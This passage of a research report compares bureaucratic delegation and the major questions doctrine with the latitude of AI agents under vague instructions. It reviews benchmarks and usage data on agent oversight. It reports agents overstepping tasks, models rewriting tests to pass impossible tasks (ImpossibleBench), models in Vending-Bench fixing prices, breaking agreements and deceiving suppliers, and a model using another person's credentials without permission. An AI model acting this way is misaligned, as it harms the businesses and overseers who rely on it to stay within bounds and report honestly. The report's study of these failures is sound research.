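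The ruling also came only after the government had collected more than $200 billion, and the Court gave no guidance on refunds, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Media Roundup*. If the only check on an agent is a later ruling about what its instruction meant, the agent has latitude until then to do things that turn out to be forbidden.

### Capacity, reputation and independence

Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) comes closer to testing the effect of ability. He compares three US departments between 1862 and 1928. The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture developed skilled staffs, tried out new programmes and won supporters in different parties and regions. Politicians increasingly let them pursue their own policies. The Department of the Interior, which had less capacity and a weaker reputation, did not gain comparable freedom.

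One of the Department of Agriculture's programmes began in the early 1900s, when Seaman Knapp organised demonstrations of better methods on southern farms. A private foundation helped pay to expand them. Congress gave this kind of work a permanent national basis only in 1914, after the department had shown it could do the work.

Ability explains part of this, because the department needed people who understood farming and could persuade farmers. The comparison also makes national politics a less likely explanation, since all three departments dealt with the same Congresses. But the departments had different tasks and supporters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of capacity. Carpenter also gives great weight to reputation. Once an agency has a popular programme, stopping it hurts politicians. That resembles the rise in real authority in Aghion and Tirole's model, where a principal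 supervises a capable agent less closely.

The farm programme also combined the two effects that this report separates. The department's greater reach came first and produced something people valued, and Congress then gave it a formal grant. A researcher who read only the statutes would date the growth in the department's role to 1914, about a decade late. Someone who read only an AI agent's written duties could make the same mistake if the agent began negotiating small discounts under a general instruction and managers later added negotiation to its duties.

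Martino Maggetti's *De facto independence after delegation* (2007) studies a different gap between law and practice. It compares Western European regulators using fuzzy-set analysis, which scores how fully each case meets a condition and then identifies combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. Formal independence in law was neither necessary nor sufficient for a regulator to be independent of politicians and industry in practice. An agency's age, its participation in European networks of regulators and the number of political actors able to block a change all mattered.

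Older agencies and those in international networks may have more expertise, which would fit the argument about ability. But age also gives an agency time to establish routines and distance itself from the politicians who created it, and when several actors can block a new law, that protects an agency however competent it is. A regulator may also be independent of outside pressure but have little effective latitude, because few outcomes are within its power. Maggetti's result supports the narrower point that a legal text is an unreliable guide to how an agency works in practice.

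### The major questions doctrine

US courts have developed a remedy for agencies that find large powers in old texts. Under the *major questions doctrine*, officials who claim an extraordinary power must point to clear authorisation from Congress. A reading that the words merely permit is not enough. In *Learning Resources*, only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, but the opinion describes several earlier cases that turned on similar reasoning. The Court rejected the claimed power in each of these:

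| Words in the statute | Power the government claimed | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| "best system of emission reduction" | To move electricity generation away from coal | Billions of dollars in compliance costs |
| "safe and healthful working conditions" | To impose a vaccine mandate | 84 million people |
| "waive or modify" rules on student aid | To cancel student debt | $430 billion |

Justice Gorsuch lists four questions to help judges apply the doctrine: whether officials are using an old statute for a new purpose, how earlier officials understood it, whether the action matches the agency's expertise, and whether the claim depends on obscure wording. Only the last can be answered from the text alone. In the terms of the formal argument, the doctrine removes a plan from P if it is both very large and unlike anything the agent has done before, unless the principal clearly included it. The doctrine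 therefore places the strongest limits on the kind of plan that greater reach makes possible.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett gives the example of a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to "make sure the kids have fun". The babysitter takes the children to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. The children have fun, but Barrett thinks most people would say the trip went beyond the instruction. She regards this as ordinary interpretation, in which context shows what the words mean. Gorsuch thinks the example depends on a separate rule about delegated power, because the trip might have been fine if the parent had given the same instruction to the other parent.

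Their disagreement affects how much the doctrine restricts an agent. Barrett thinks indirect clues can be enough to show that the principal intended to grant a large power. If the parent had left amusement park tickets on the table, the trip might be allowed. Barrett understands Gorsuch to require precise words for every major power. Gorsuch denies requiring particular words, but he does want specific language instead of general terms.

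Gorsuch bases the doctrine mainly on the Constitution, which gives federal lawmaking power to Congress alone, and on the need to stop officials from using loose wording to take that power. He thinks this protection is especially important because Congress can rarely take a power back. The president can veto a law that would return it. Most firms with AI agents need this protection less, since they can usually cancel an agent's access. They need it more if the agent can do something irreversible before anyone notices, such as delete the only copy of a database.

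### Objections to the doctrine

Kagan mainly objects that the doctrine can defeat what Congress wanted. In her dissent in *West Virginia*, she argued that legislators deliberately use broad language because they often know too little to regulate a subject sensibly and cannot anticipate how circumstances will change. A court that demands specific authority for each large new act takes away the flexibility they meant to give agencies. She agreed with the result in the tariff case without relying on the doctrine, because she thought the ordinary reading of the statute already excluded tariffs.

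Gorsuch replies that officials can also exploit broad language, and that a strict reading protects the principal. No general rule for reading instructions can suit every firm. A firm that wants its agent to find savings nobody has considered will lose some of them under a strict rule, while a firm that mainly fears an expensive surprise may accept that loss.

Others object to courts making the rule at all. Leiter (2014) argues in the paper *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* that the Court invented a presumption that risks misreading Congress and undermines the separation of powers. At the time, courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024. Gorsuch answers that the demand for clear authority is much older, and cites cases on corporations, private agents and railway commissions. Barrett accepts that these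 cases support a background convention for reading texts, but doubts that they authorize judges to reject a statute's most natural meaning.

The doctrine is also vague. The Cato Institute's *West Virginia v. EPA: Some Answers about Major Questions* criticises the Court for asking whether a question was major before analysing the statute properly, which left lower courts with little guidance. The tariff case did not clarify the doctrine. Three justices applied it, three thought it unnecessary, and the main dissent argued that the statute was clear enough and that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

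Relying on novelty has another drawback. If an agency leaves a power unused for decades, perhaps because no problem required it, judges may treat its restraint as evidence that the power never existed. This gives officials a reason to use a power early, on something small, to set a precedent. An AI agent's record could mislead in the same way. The first cloud agent never changed supplier because it couldn't, so its record does not show whether the firm would have allowed a change.

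A firm could still adopt a similar rule and require express approval for any act much larger than those its agent has taken before. Unlike a court, the firm could apply the rule before the agent acts. But unless software or a person checks every plan, the agent would have to recognise when an act is large and new, and stop to ask. Experiments can test how reliably AI agents do that.

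## Experiments that give AI agents underspecified instructions

An agent can ask before doing something large or new only if it notices that its instruction leaves the matter open. In experiments, AI agents often fail to notice, or they guess instead of asking. Most of these experiments vary the wording of the instruction, so they can't test whether the same wording gives a more capable agent more discretion. Experiments that give several models the same prompt come closer to testing this. In some clear cases, stronger models found new ways to carry out the task, but the range of methods doesn't grow steadily as models get stronger.

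### One task in 32 wordings

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* reports results from UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 tasks in running software, such as deleting old branches of code, restarting a test system or silencing an alert. The researchers based each task on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the published behaviour of a tool, and produced 32 versions of each instruction. The versions state the intended action at four levels of clarity and identify its target at four levels of precision. Half of them also suggest that the action affects a shared or live system, where a mistake would spread and be hard to undo. All 32 versions have the same software environment, tools and correct action.

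The agents could run commands without approval. After each run, a program compared the system with its earlier state. A run was a *safe success* if the agent took the intended action and did nothing else. It was an *overstep* if the agent changed the wrong object, or did something broader or more destructive than the task required. The researchers tested five combinations of a model and a *harness*, which is the software that passes information to the model and runs its commands.

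| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, as a share of runs in which it acted | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex 5.1 mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
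| Codex, Codex 5.1 mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

Agents crossed a boundary in 27.0 to 46.3 percent of all runs. The paper's abstract reports a range of 55.8 to 67.8 percent, which covers only runs in which the agent acted. DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rates of both safe success and overstepping because it acted so often and hardly ever asked a question. When it acted, it overstepped about as often as most other agents.

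Vagueness about the target reduced safe successes the most. When the instruction named one exact object, 67.9 percent of the runs in which agents acted were safe successes. With the vaguest descriptions of the target, only 8.6 percent were, and agents changed a wrong object in 75.1 percent. They could have stopped instead, but the share of runs in which they acted fell only from 70.9 to 59.5 percent. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, reducing safe successes from 50.9 to 29.4 percent of the runs in which agents acted. An agent can often work out what to do to a clearly named server, but it may be unable to tell which of three servers the user meant.

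Hinting that a mistake would spread barely changed the agents' behaviour. Agents acted in 64.0 percent of runs with that hint, and in 65.5 percent when the wording suggested that a mistake would stay contained. Of the runs in which they acted, 43.0 and 42.4 percent respectively were safe successes. The benchmark has only two levels of this hint, so a blunter warning might have more effect. These combined figures also give extra weight to DeepSeek-v4, the least cautious of the models.

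How often agents did more than necessary varied widely with the systems a task involved. They did so in 14.4 percent of runs on tasks such as closing issues and reassigning work, 59.8 percent on deploying software and routing traffic, and 77.2 percent on infrastructure and monitoring. The researchers attribute the two higher rates to shared controls, through which a change meant for one service can affect many others. This comparison is the closest UnderSpecBench comes to varying reach, but the groups also differ in other ways, and each contains only a handful of tasks.

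UnderSpecBench cannot test the main claim because it varies P, the plans that the instruction allows, but not F(k), the plans that the agent can carry out. Comparing models doesn't solve this, because the tasks are designed to be easy to complete but hard to complete safely, so a more capable model can carry out few plans that a less capable one can't.

The benchmark also accepts only one correct action per task. Suppose a firm with three old test servers tells an agent "Delete the old test server", and the agent deletes the wrong one. UnderSpecBench would count this as an overstep, but "drift" is a better description because the wording allowed it. Other oversteps, such as changes to a protected resource, probably do break the instruction. The overstep rate therefore includes both actions that misuse the agent's latitude and actions that go beyond it.

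### Restrictions that nobody states

*AM-Bench* separates these two more clearly because it records both whether an agent finished its task and whether it kept to the intended restrictions. Each of its 48 tasks has one complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the restrictions are ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran five models in four harnesses, three times per version, for 20,160 runs in total.

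With complete instructions, agents followed the restrictions in 98.7 percent of runs. When the instructions left the restrictions out, agents followed them in 4.7 percent of runs, though they completed about as many tasks (77.5 percent, compared with 77.0 percent with complete instructions). In one combination of model and harness that the researchers examined closely, the agent used a restricted tool in 0.7 percent of runs with complete instructions and in 99.3 percent when the restrictions were left out.

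Nobody had told the agents in these runs about the restrictions, so they were not disobeying when they used means that the wording no longer excluded. This supports one part of the argument about latitude, that agents do use the means an instruction leaves open, even when the principal would have objected. It also shows how much stating a condition can change what agents do. The rates are weak evidence about ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately gave the agents access to restricted tools and, in some tasks, changed the tool descriptions along with the request.

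### The same prompt for several models

To see the reach effect, researchers have to give different models the same prompt. Some tests do this, although they were usually designed to study misconduct or profit.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the automatic tests attached to programming tasks so that no correct program could pass them. In the main experiments, the prompt told agents to follow the specification, not to change the tests, and to stop and report any flawed ones, so an agent that passed had broken its instructions.

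GPT-5, which did best on the original tasks, passed 76 percent of the impossible tasks in one version of a realistic benchmark and 54 percent in another. More capable models generally passed more of the impossible tasks. The exception was Anthropic's Claude family, where the newer and more capable Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 broke the instruction less often than the older Sonnet 3.7.

Zhong and colleagues also sorted the violations into four kinds of workaround, making theirs one of the few studies to compare the range of methods that models use under one prompt. GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, used all four kinds, each in more than 14 percent of their violations. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder used one kind, changing the tests, in more than 79 percent of theirs. This difference does not show up in the overall rates, since Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 broke the instruction in 50 and 54 percent of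 runs in the second version. Making the tests read-only works particularly well against Opus 4.1 because it blocks that model's main method, while models with several methods can switch to another.

This result fits the formal argument, in which banning one means still leaves a versatile agent with many plans. But the plans here fall outside P, because the prompt ruled out all four workarounds. The result is evidence that some models can carry out more plans than others, and that they will carry out plans their instructions forbid, but it doesn't show that the instructions gave them more latitude.

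Zhong and colleagues also found that the same change in wording restricts some models much more than others. On simpler programming tasks, replacing a loose prompt with the strictest one cut GPT-5's violation rate from 92 to 1 percent, but o3's only from above 85 percent to 33 percent. On the more realistic tasks, a similar change cut GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 percent. Letting agents hand an impossible task to a human reduced GPT-5's rate to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

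### A new plan made of permitted steps

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a clearer example of the reach effect, from a test of customer service at a simulated airline. The airline's rules forbid changes to basic economy bookings, and the test's designers expected agents to refuse a customer who asked for a change. Opus 4.5 upgraded the customer to a different cabin, which the rules allowed, and then changed the flights, which the rules allowed for that cabin.

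Every model had the same rules, and Opus 4.5 gained an additional outcome by combining two permitted acts. The case meets the formal argument's conditions if weaker models really could not find the plan and the airline would accept it. An airline that wants passengers to pay for flexibility might be content with an upgrade fee, but if it wants its cheapest fares to be final, its rules have allowed something it didn't intend. Anthropic regarded the solution as legitimate, but the test's designers had evidently not thought of it.

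### A business told to maximise its balance

The longest series of same-prompt comparisons uses a simulated vending machine business. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent tools to read and write emails, search for products, and check its stock and money. The agent had to instruct a second agent to do physical work, such as filling the machine and collecting cash. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which runs the test. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, every model receives the same simple instruction to maximise its bank balance after one simulated year.

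The instruction sets a goal but leaves the method open, much like "reduce our cloud bill". Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the current version adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and that a model's score is its average final balance over five runs. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018, beating the previous record of $5,478 set by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives a record average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, but says it came from competitive operation, so it may not be comparable. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

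The best average result that models reach under this instruction has risen from $5,478 to $8,018, a difference an owner would consider material. This is some evidence of greater effective latitude, but it is incomplete because averages don't show how widely a model's results vary, and a model can earn more just by doing the same things better.

Andon Labs' accounts describe in more detail how the models earned their money. Many come from Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version in which several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. In results from July 2026, Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the three began to coordinate prices, and that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reports that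 Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being asked, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

The instruction arguably covers selling to other businesses, even though this is a new way to make money, because the owner asked for a higher balance and didn't say where the money should come from. But price fixing is illegal in most countries, and few owners could reasonably claim that "maximise the balance" authorised it. Opus 5's offer combined the two, so a single email can be partly within the instruction and partly outside it.

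Newer models in the series did not steadily use a wider range of means. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all used deception and tried to gain power over competitors. Their successor, Opus 4.8, did neither, and agreed to fix prices less often. It also earned much less than Opus 4.7, sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, and accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 then returned to some of the older tactics, including false claims to a supplier, but still earned less than Opus 4.7. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

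Several things besides ability could explain this. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to make agreements, although its rate of emails about coordinating prices was also more than twice as high. Both models often recognised that they were in a simulation and treated this as a reason why misconduct would hurt nobody. A model that declines a tactic may still be able to carry it out. Models' behaviour in Vending-Bench is therefore a poor measure of what they can do, and a better measure of which of those things they choose to do.

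The newest model is also not always the most capable at this task. Opus 4.8 earned less at its highest setting for reasoning effort than at a lower one. At the highest setting, it produced about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that this filled its working memory, so it had to condense its records more often and lost information.

Differences in prompts also complicate comparisons. *Andon Labs*, a reference page on the company, quotes the Arena prompt for Mythos Preview, which adds that the agents are competing and includes a threat to shut down the less profitable ones. The Arena and the single-player test therefore use different prompts. Two Arena contests may also have different environments, because the opponents are part of the environment. For example, Opus 4.8 competed with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in one contest, and with GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 in another.

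Results in business simulations also reflect ordinary incompetence. *AutoVend* (2026) gives a single agent 20 vending machines in different kinds of location, with a shared warehouse and a charge for every restocking visit. Four of the five AI agents tested did worse than a simple program that followed fixed rules for managing stock. If one agent runs out of drinks and another doesn't, their outcomes differ, but that hardly shows that the instruction gave one of them more discretion.

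### Whether abler agents ask more or infer better

Comparisons between models give little evidence that more capable agents generally use their extra options sparingly, though an agent might do so if it also understood its principal better.

*AM-Bench* includes two pairs of smaller and larger models. Averaged over the six kinds of incomplete instruction, the larger GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 17.0 percent of runs and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna in 13.6 percent. For DeepSeek, the smaller Flash did better, succeeding in 24.8 percent of runs to the larger Pro's 19.5 percent. In each pair, the model with the higher average did better on 34 of the 48 tasks. Slowness explains much of the DeepSeek result, since Pro failed to finish within the five-minute limit in 17.5 percent of runs and Flash in 0.3 percent. The two GPT models had the highest success rates of all five models when instructions were complete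 but the lowest when they were incomplete, so doing well on well-specified tasks evidently does not guarantee good guesses about missing details.

All five models failed every time the restrictions were missing, probably because they had little or nothing to infer the restrictions from. A fairer test of inference would include clues about the principal's wishes in old messages or company records.

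Factors other than ability also affect whether agents ask questions. In UnderSpecBench, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, asked in 38 to 45 percent of runs, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in fewer than 2 percent. Codex 5.1 mini asked about three times as often in OpenAI's harness, the software around the model, as in OpenCode. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* suggests that OpenAI's harness makes asking a more obvious option. In *AM-Bench*, how often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6 percent of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three. A firm could therefore get more questions from the same model by changing the harness.

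Agents mostly ask about gaps they can see. In *AM-Bench*, they asked in 31.8 percent of runs with no stated goal, but in only 4.9 percent of runs with missing restrictions. An agent can tell when it has no goal, but an instruction that omits a restriction looks complete. UnderSpecBench shows a similar pattern. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, probably because they could see several candidates and ask which one the user meant. As the intended action became vaguer, the share of runs in which Haiku in Claude Code asked questions rose from 30.2 to 63.1 percent, then fell to 49.6 percent at the vaguest level.

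This suggests that a rule telling agents to seek approval for anything large or unusual may work poorly. UnderSpecBench's finding that agents mostly ignored hints of wide consequences suggests the same.

It is also unclear how much the questions would help, because nobody answered them in *AM-Bench*. *AM-Bench* estimated the benefit by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with that agent's average result under complete instructions. By this estimate, the success rate would rise from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2 percent when the restrictions were missing. The estimate is generous, since it assumes that one question gets the agent everything it needs to know and ignores anything the agent did wrong before asking.

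Developers give mixed reports about whether their newer models stay within their tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes earlier models that sometimes treated a user's follow-up message as a new goal and lost track of the original request or its constraints. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra keeps track of both. If so, a condition that a firm adds on the first day of a long project is more likely to still limit the agent's discretion in the third week. But this report comes from a product announcement, and it concerns stated constraints, which are easier to respect than unstated ones.

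Anthropic's reports are less encouraging. Anthropic noted that Opus 4.6 used another person's credentials without permission, instead of asking, in a test that required access it did not have. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's review of the model's documentation, notes that Anthropic attributed some of Opus 5's weaknesses in biology to poor judgement of a task's scope, which led the model to build more than the task required. But Anthropic also reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models, five days before Andon Labs published the results with the 11 broken agreements. TechFeed points out that Anthropic relied on standard audits, whereas Andon Labs ran a long competition for money, and a model may behave well in one and badly in the other.

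### The missing experiment

None of these experiments changes only the agent's ability and then counts what it can do within its instruction. Records from real businesses rarely help, because firms tend to change several things at once. For example, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a real shop in Project Vend. In the project's second phase, the model, instructions, tools and division of roles all changed together, so, as IntuitionLabs observes, nobody can say which of them changed the results.

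A direct test could use a simulated firm with a realistic set of cloud accounts. Six or more models of increasing ability would each receive the instruction "reduce our cloud bill", with the same accounts, harness and limits on time and spending. Researchers would then record three things for each model:

- the number of distinct means it uses, such as resizing servers, rewriting software and renegotiating contracts
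- the length of its plans, counted as steps that depend on earlier ones
- the spread of outcomes for the firm, including the bill, the reliability of its services and its commitments to suppliers

Before the runs begin, people playing the firm's managers should decide which outcomes the instruction permits and which they consider materially different. UnderSpecBench recognises only one acceptable action, which leaves the agent no discretion, and Vending-Bench scores the final balance however the agent earned it. The managers will sometimes disagree, especially about a change of supplier. Researchers could then report results both with and without the disputed outcomes.

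The design also has to separate what an agent can do from what it chooses to do. In a second set of runs, researchers would describe each permitted outcome and ask the agent to bring it about. The outcomes it achieves reliably make up its effective latitude, and the outcomes it produces when told only to reduce the bill show how it uses that latitude. The second set of runs also excludes accidents, because an incompetent agent that deletes servers at random could produce many different outcomes but could produce few of them when asked.

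Two more instructions would serve as controls. If the reach effect is real, it should be large for some wordings and absent for others:

| Instruction | Expected change in permitted outcomes as ability rises |
|---|---|
| "Reduce our cloud bill" | Largest increase |
| "Reduce our cloud bill. You may only list, resize and delete servers" | Smaller increase |
| "Delete these four servers on Friday" | No increase |

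If the spread of outcomes grew equally under all three, something other than latitude would have to explain it, such as mistakes or disobedience.

Detecting rare tactics takes many runs. If an agent uses a tactic in one run out of ten, five runs have a 41 percent chance of revealing it (1 − 0.9⁵), and it would take 29 runs to raise the chance to 95 percent. Vending-Bench's five runs per model are enough for a rough average balance, but they will miss many rare tactics. Every model also needs the same number of runs, because more runs reveal more tactics even if the agent is no more capable.

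Choosing the models is difficult because successive models differ in how their developers trained them to behave as well as in ability, as Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 do. Researchers could vary ability within one model by changing how long it may reason, but Opus 4.8 earned less when it reasoned more. It would be safer to rank the models by their results on an initial test of fully specified tasks in the same simulated firm than by release date or size.

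The experiment should also use at least two harnesses, because a ranking of models based on one might not hold in another. In *AM-Bench*, switching from one harness to another raised DeepSeek Pro's success rate by 8.6 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. The experiment should allow enough time for slow models to finish.

The experiment could also test how well agents infer intent. In half of the runs, the firm's old emails would show that the manager values a long relationship with the current supplier. In the other half, they would show that she has wanted to leave for years. If more capable agents infer intent better, they should keep the supplier in the first case and consider alternatives in the second, even though the instruction and permissions are identical. They might then be able to achieve more outcomes on request but choose from a narrower range when the instruction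 is vague. They would have more latitude and use it more as the firm wished.

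## What usage records and incident reports show about deployed agents

Companies that sell AI agents can see roughly how people use them. Their records show users setting agents longer tasks and approving fewer steps individually. Much of this is the grant effect, since users are choosing to hand over more. The records give only weak evidence of the reach effect, because users changed their requests and supervision at the same time as developers changed the models. Incident reports show some ways agents go beyond what their principals meant to allow, but not how often this happens or whether more capable agents do it more.

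### How long an agent works before it stops

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose February 2026 study of agents in practice drew on two sources. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, researchers could follow sessions from start to finish. The service that other firms use to build their own agents on Claude covers more kinds of work, but there Anthropic could examine only single *tool calls*, such as one command or one change to a file.

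Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code from when Claude started work until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in the three months to January 2026. The growth in independent work was therefore confined to a small minority of requests.

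A more capable model doesn't necessarily take longer turns. It may finish a given job sooner, or split it among several helpers that work at once, and both shorten the turn. But turns get longer when users trust it with bigger jobs. Anthropic could measure only the net effect on turn length.

The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. Anthropic argues that their length would have jumped with each new model if ability alone decided how independently Claude works. It suggests that experienced users came to trust the tool and set it more ambitious tasks, and that the product improved. Users' trust and ambition are part of the grant effect, but a better product can let an agent do more even if the model stays the same.

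This argument rules out ability as the only cause, but ability may still have mattered a lot. Users need time to find out what a new model can do, so the tasks they set could grow gradually even after a sudden gain in ability. Turn length could also fail to reflect an increase in how much a model can do if the model also gets faster. If a new model can complete twice as many steps and takes half as long over each, its turns last as long as the old model's.

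The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic says the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If so, changes in users and tasks can affect turn length without any change in the agent. But Latent Space, a publication on AI engineering, notes that the longest turns recovered with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. The timing could be a coincidence, but a recovery is also what one would expect if the agent's ability affected turn length.

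Anthropic's figures for its own staff suggest that ability played a larger part. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Trust alone can't explain the higher success rate, but better instructions or better software around the model might. The staff also probably weren't setting the same tasks in December as in August.

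### Approvals, interruptions and fatigue

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, so a user who turns this off is clearly granting it more discretion. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent.

New and experienced users had access to much the same models, so the difference probably has more to do with the users than with the agent. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start, rather than growing to trust the agent. They may also have been using a newer model by their 750th session, so the agent's greater ability could explain part of the rise.

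Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting, which users stated or Claude inferred, only partly fit this explanation. In 32 percent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent, the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

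Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are more pessimistic about supervision. They describe *approval fatigue*, in which people who face repeated approval requests stop paying attention to what they approve. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, makes this worse. Experienced developers take shortcuts too, such as assuming that an agent will follow its stated plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

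Mitchell and her co-authors connect these habits to an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operator practises the work, so the operator is least prepared when the system most needs correcting. Their position paper relies on other people's research, some of it on older kinds of automation. They make a good case that approval can weaken as agents do more, but they do not measure how much.

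Suppose the firm with the cloud bill requires a manager to approve every deletion, and after the first few hundred the manager approves them all without reading them. The rule still reduces the agent's formal discretion, but in practice the agent decides what to delete, so it has gained real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense. A tired manager may check less even when checking would prevent an expensive mistake, unlike their principal, who checks less when she has less to gain from it.

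People also seem to supervise agents least on the tasks that leave the agent most to decide. Anthropic examined tool calls from agents that other firms had built and found some human involvement in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67 percent on complex tasks such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Both percentages are upper bounds, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement when there was none.

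Agents also leave some decisions to users. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of cases). It also stopped to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13 percent) and to get approval before acting (11 percent).

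This is more encouraging than *AM-Bench*, where agents rarely asked about missing restrictions. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, and the records don't show how often it carried on when it should have asked. Comparing hard tasks with easy ones also doesn't show whether more capable models ask more often.

### Work done per instruction

The number of actions an agent takes between human messages is a closer measure of how much discretion an instruction gives. In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) analysed 200,000 records of its staff's Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025. Between those months, the longest run of actions per session without human input more than doubled, to about 21, and staff sent fewer messages.

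| Users and period | Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, February to August 2025 | Longest run of actions without human input, average per session | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Anthropic staff, February to August 2025 | Human messages per session | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Anthropic staff, August to December 2025 | Human interventions per session | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| All interactive Claude Code use, October 2025 to January 2026 | 99.9th percentile of turn length | under 25 minutes | over 45 minutes |

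The tasks changed as well. Their average complexity rose on a five-point scale from 3.2, typical of finding a fault in a program's imports, to 3.8, typical of building a caching system. The share of sessions that involved designing or planning code rose from 1.0 to 9.9 percent. The February and August figures therefore don't compare two agents given the same instruction.

They fit the grant effect better, and interviews with 53 of the staff support that reading. Many described starting with simple tasks and moving on to harder ones as their trust grew. They kept most decisions about high-level design and taste for themselves, but several said they kept changing this boundary as models improved. This is among the few pieces of direct evidence that people loosen their instructions for a more capable AI agent, as principals do in the formal models.

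Users had not loosened their controls on agents very far. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent of their work to Claude. The respondents knew that their employer could identify them, and Claude enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. Both factors would tend to inflate reported delegation, so the way the survey was done probably doesn't explain the low figure.

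A larger study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude took about ten actions per user message on average, and sometimes over 100. The researchers used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

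This is one of the most direct counts of discretion in use, and it confirms that ordinary instructions let the agent choose most of the means. But it counts a choice of programming language the same as a choice of which database to replace, and it doesn't show whether the agent's other options would have led to a materially different outcome. An agent could make hundreds of decisions about how to carry out a task and still have little effective latitude.

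An agent can also do more work per instruction without having more discretion. Claude took about 12 actions per message for users with expert knowledge of the task and five for novices, but the study defines expertise partly by how precise a user's directions are. An accountant who specifies exactly which rules a script must enforce may prompt a dozen actions while leaving Claude few choices, whereas a novice who asks for "something to check the accounts" may prompt only five while leaving almost everything open.

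The gap between experts and novices partly reflects what they work on. The raw number of actions for experts is more than double that for novices. When Anthropic controlled for the kind and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, there were about 9 percent more actions at each of the four steps from novice to expert, which compounds to 41 percent.

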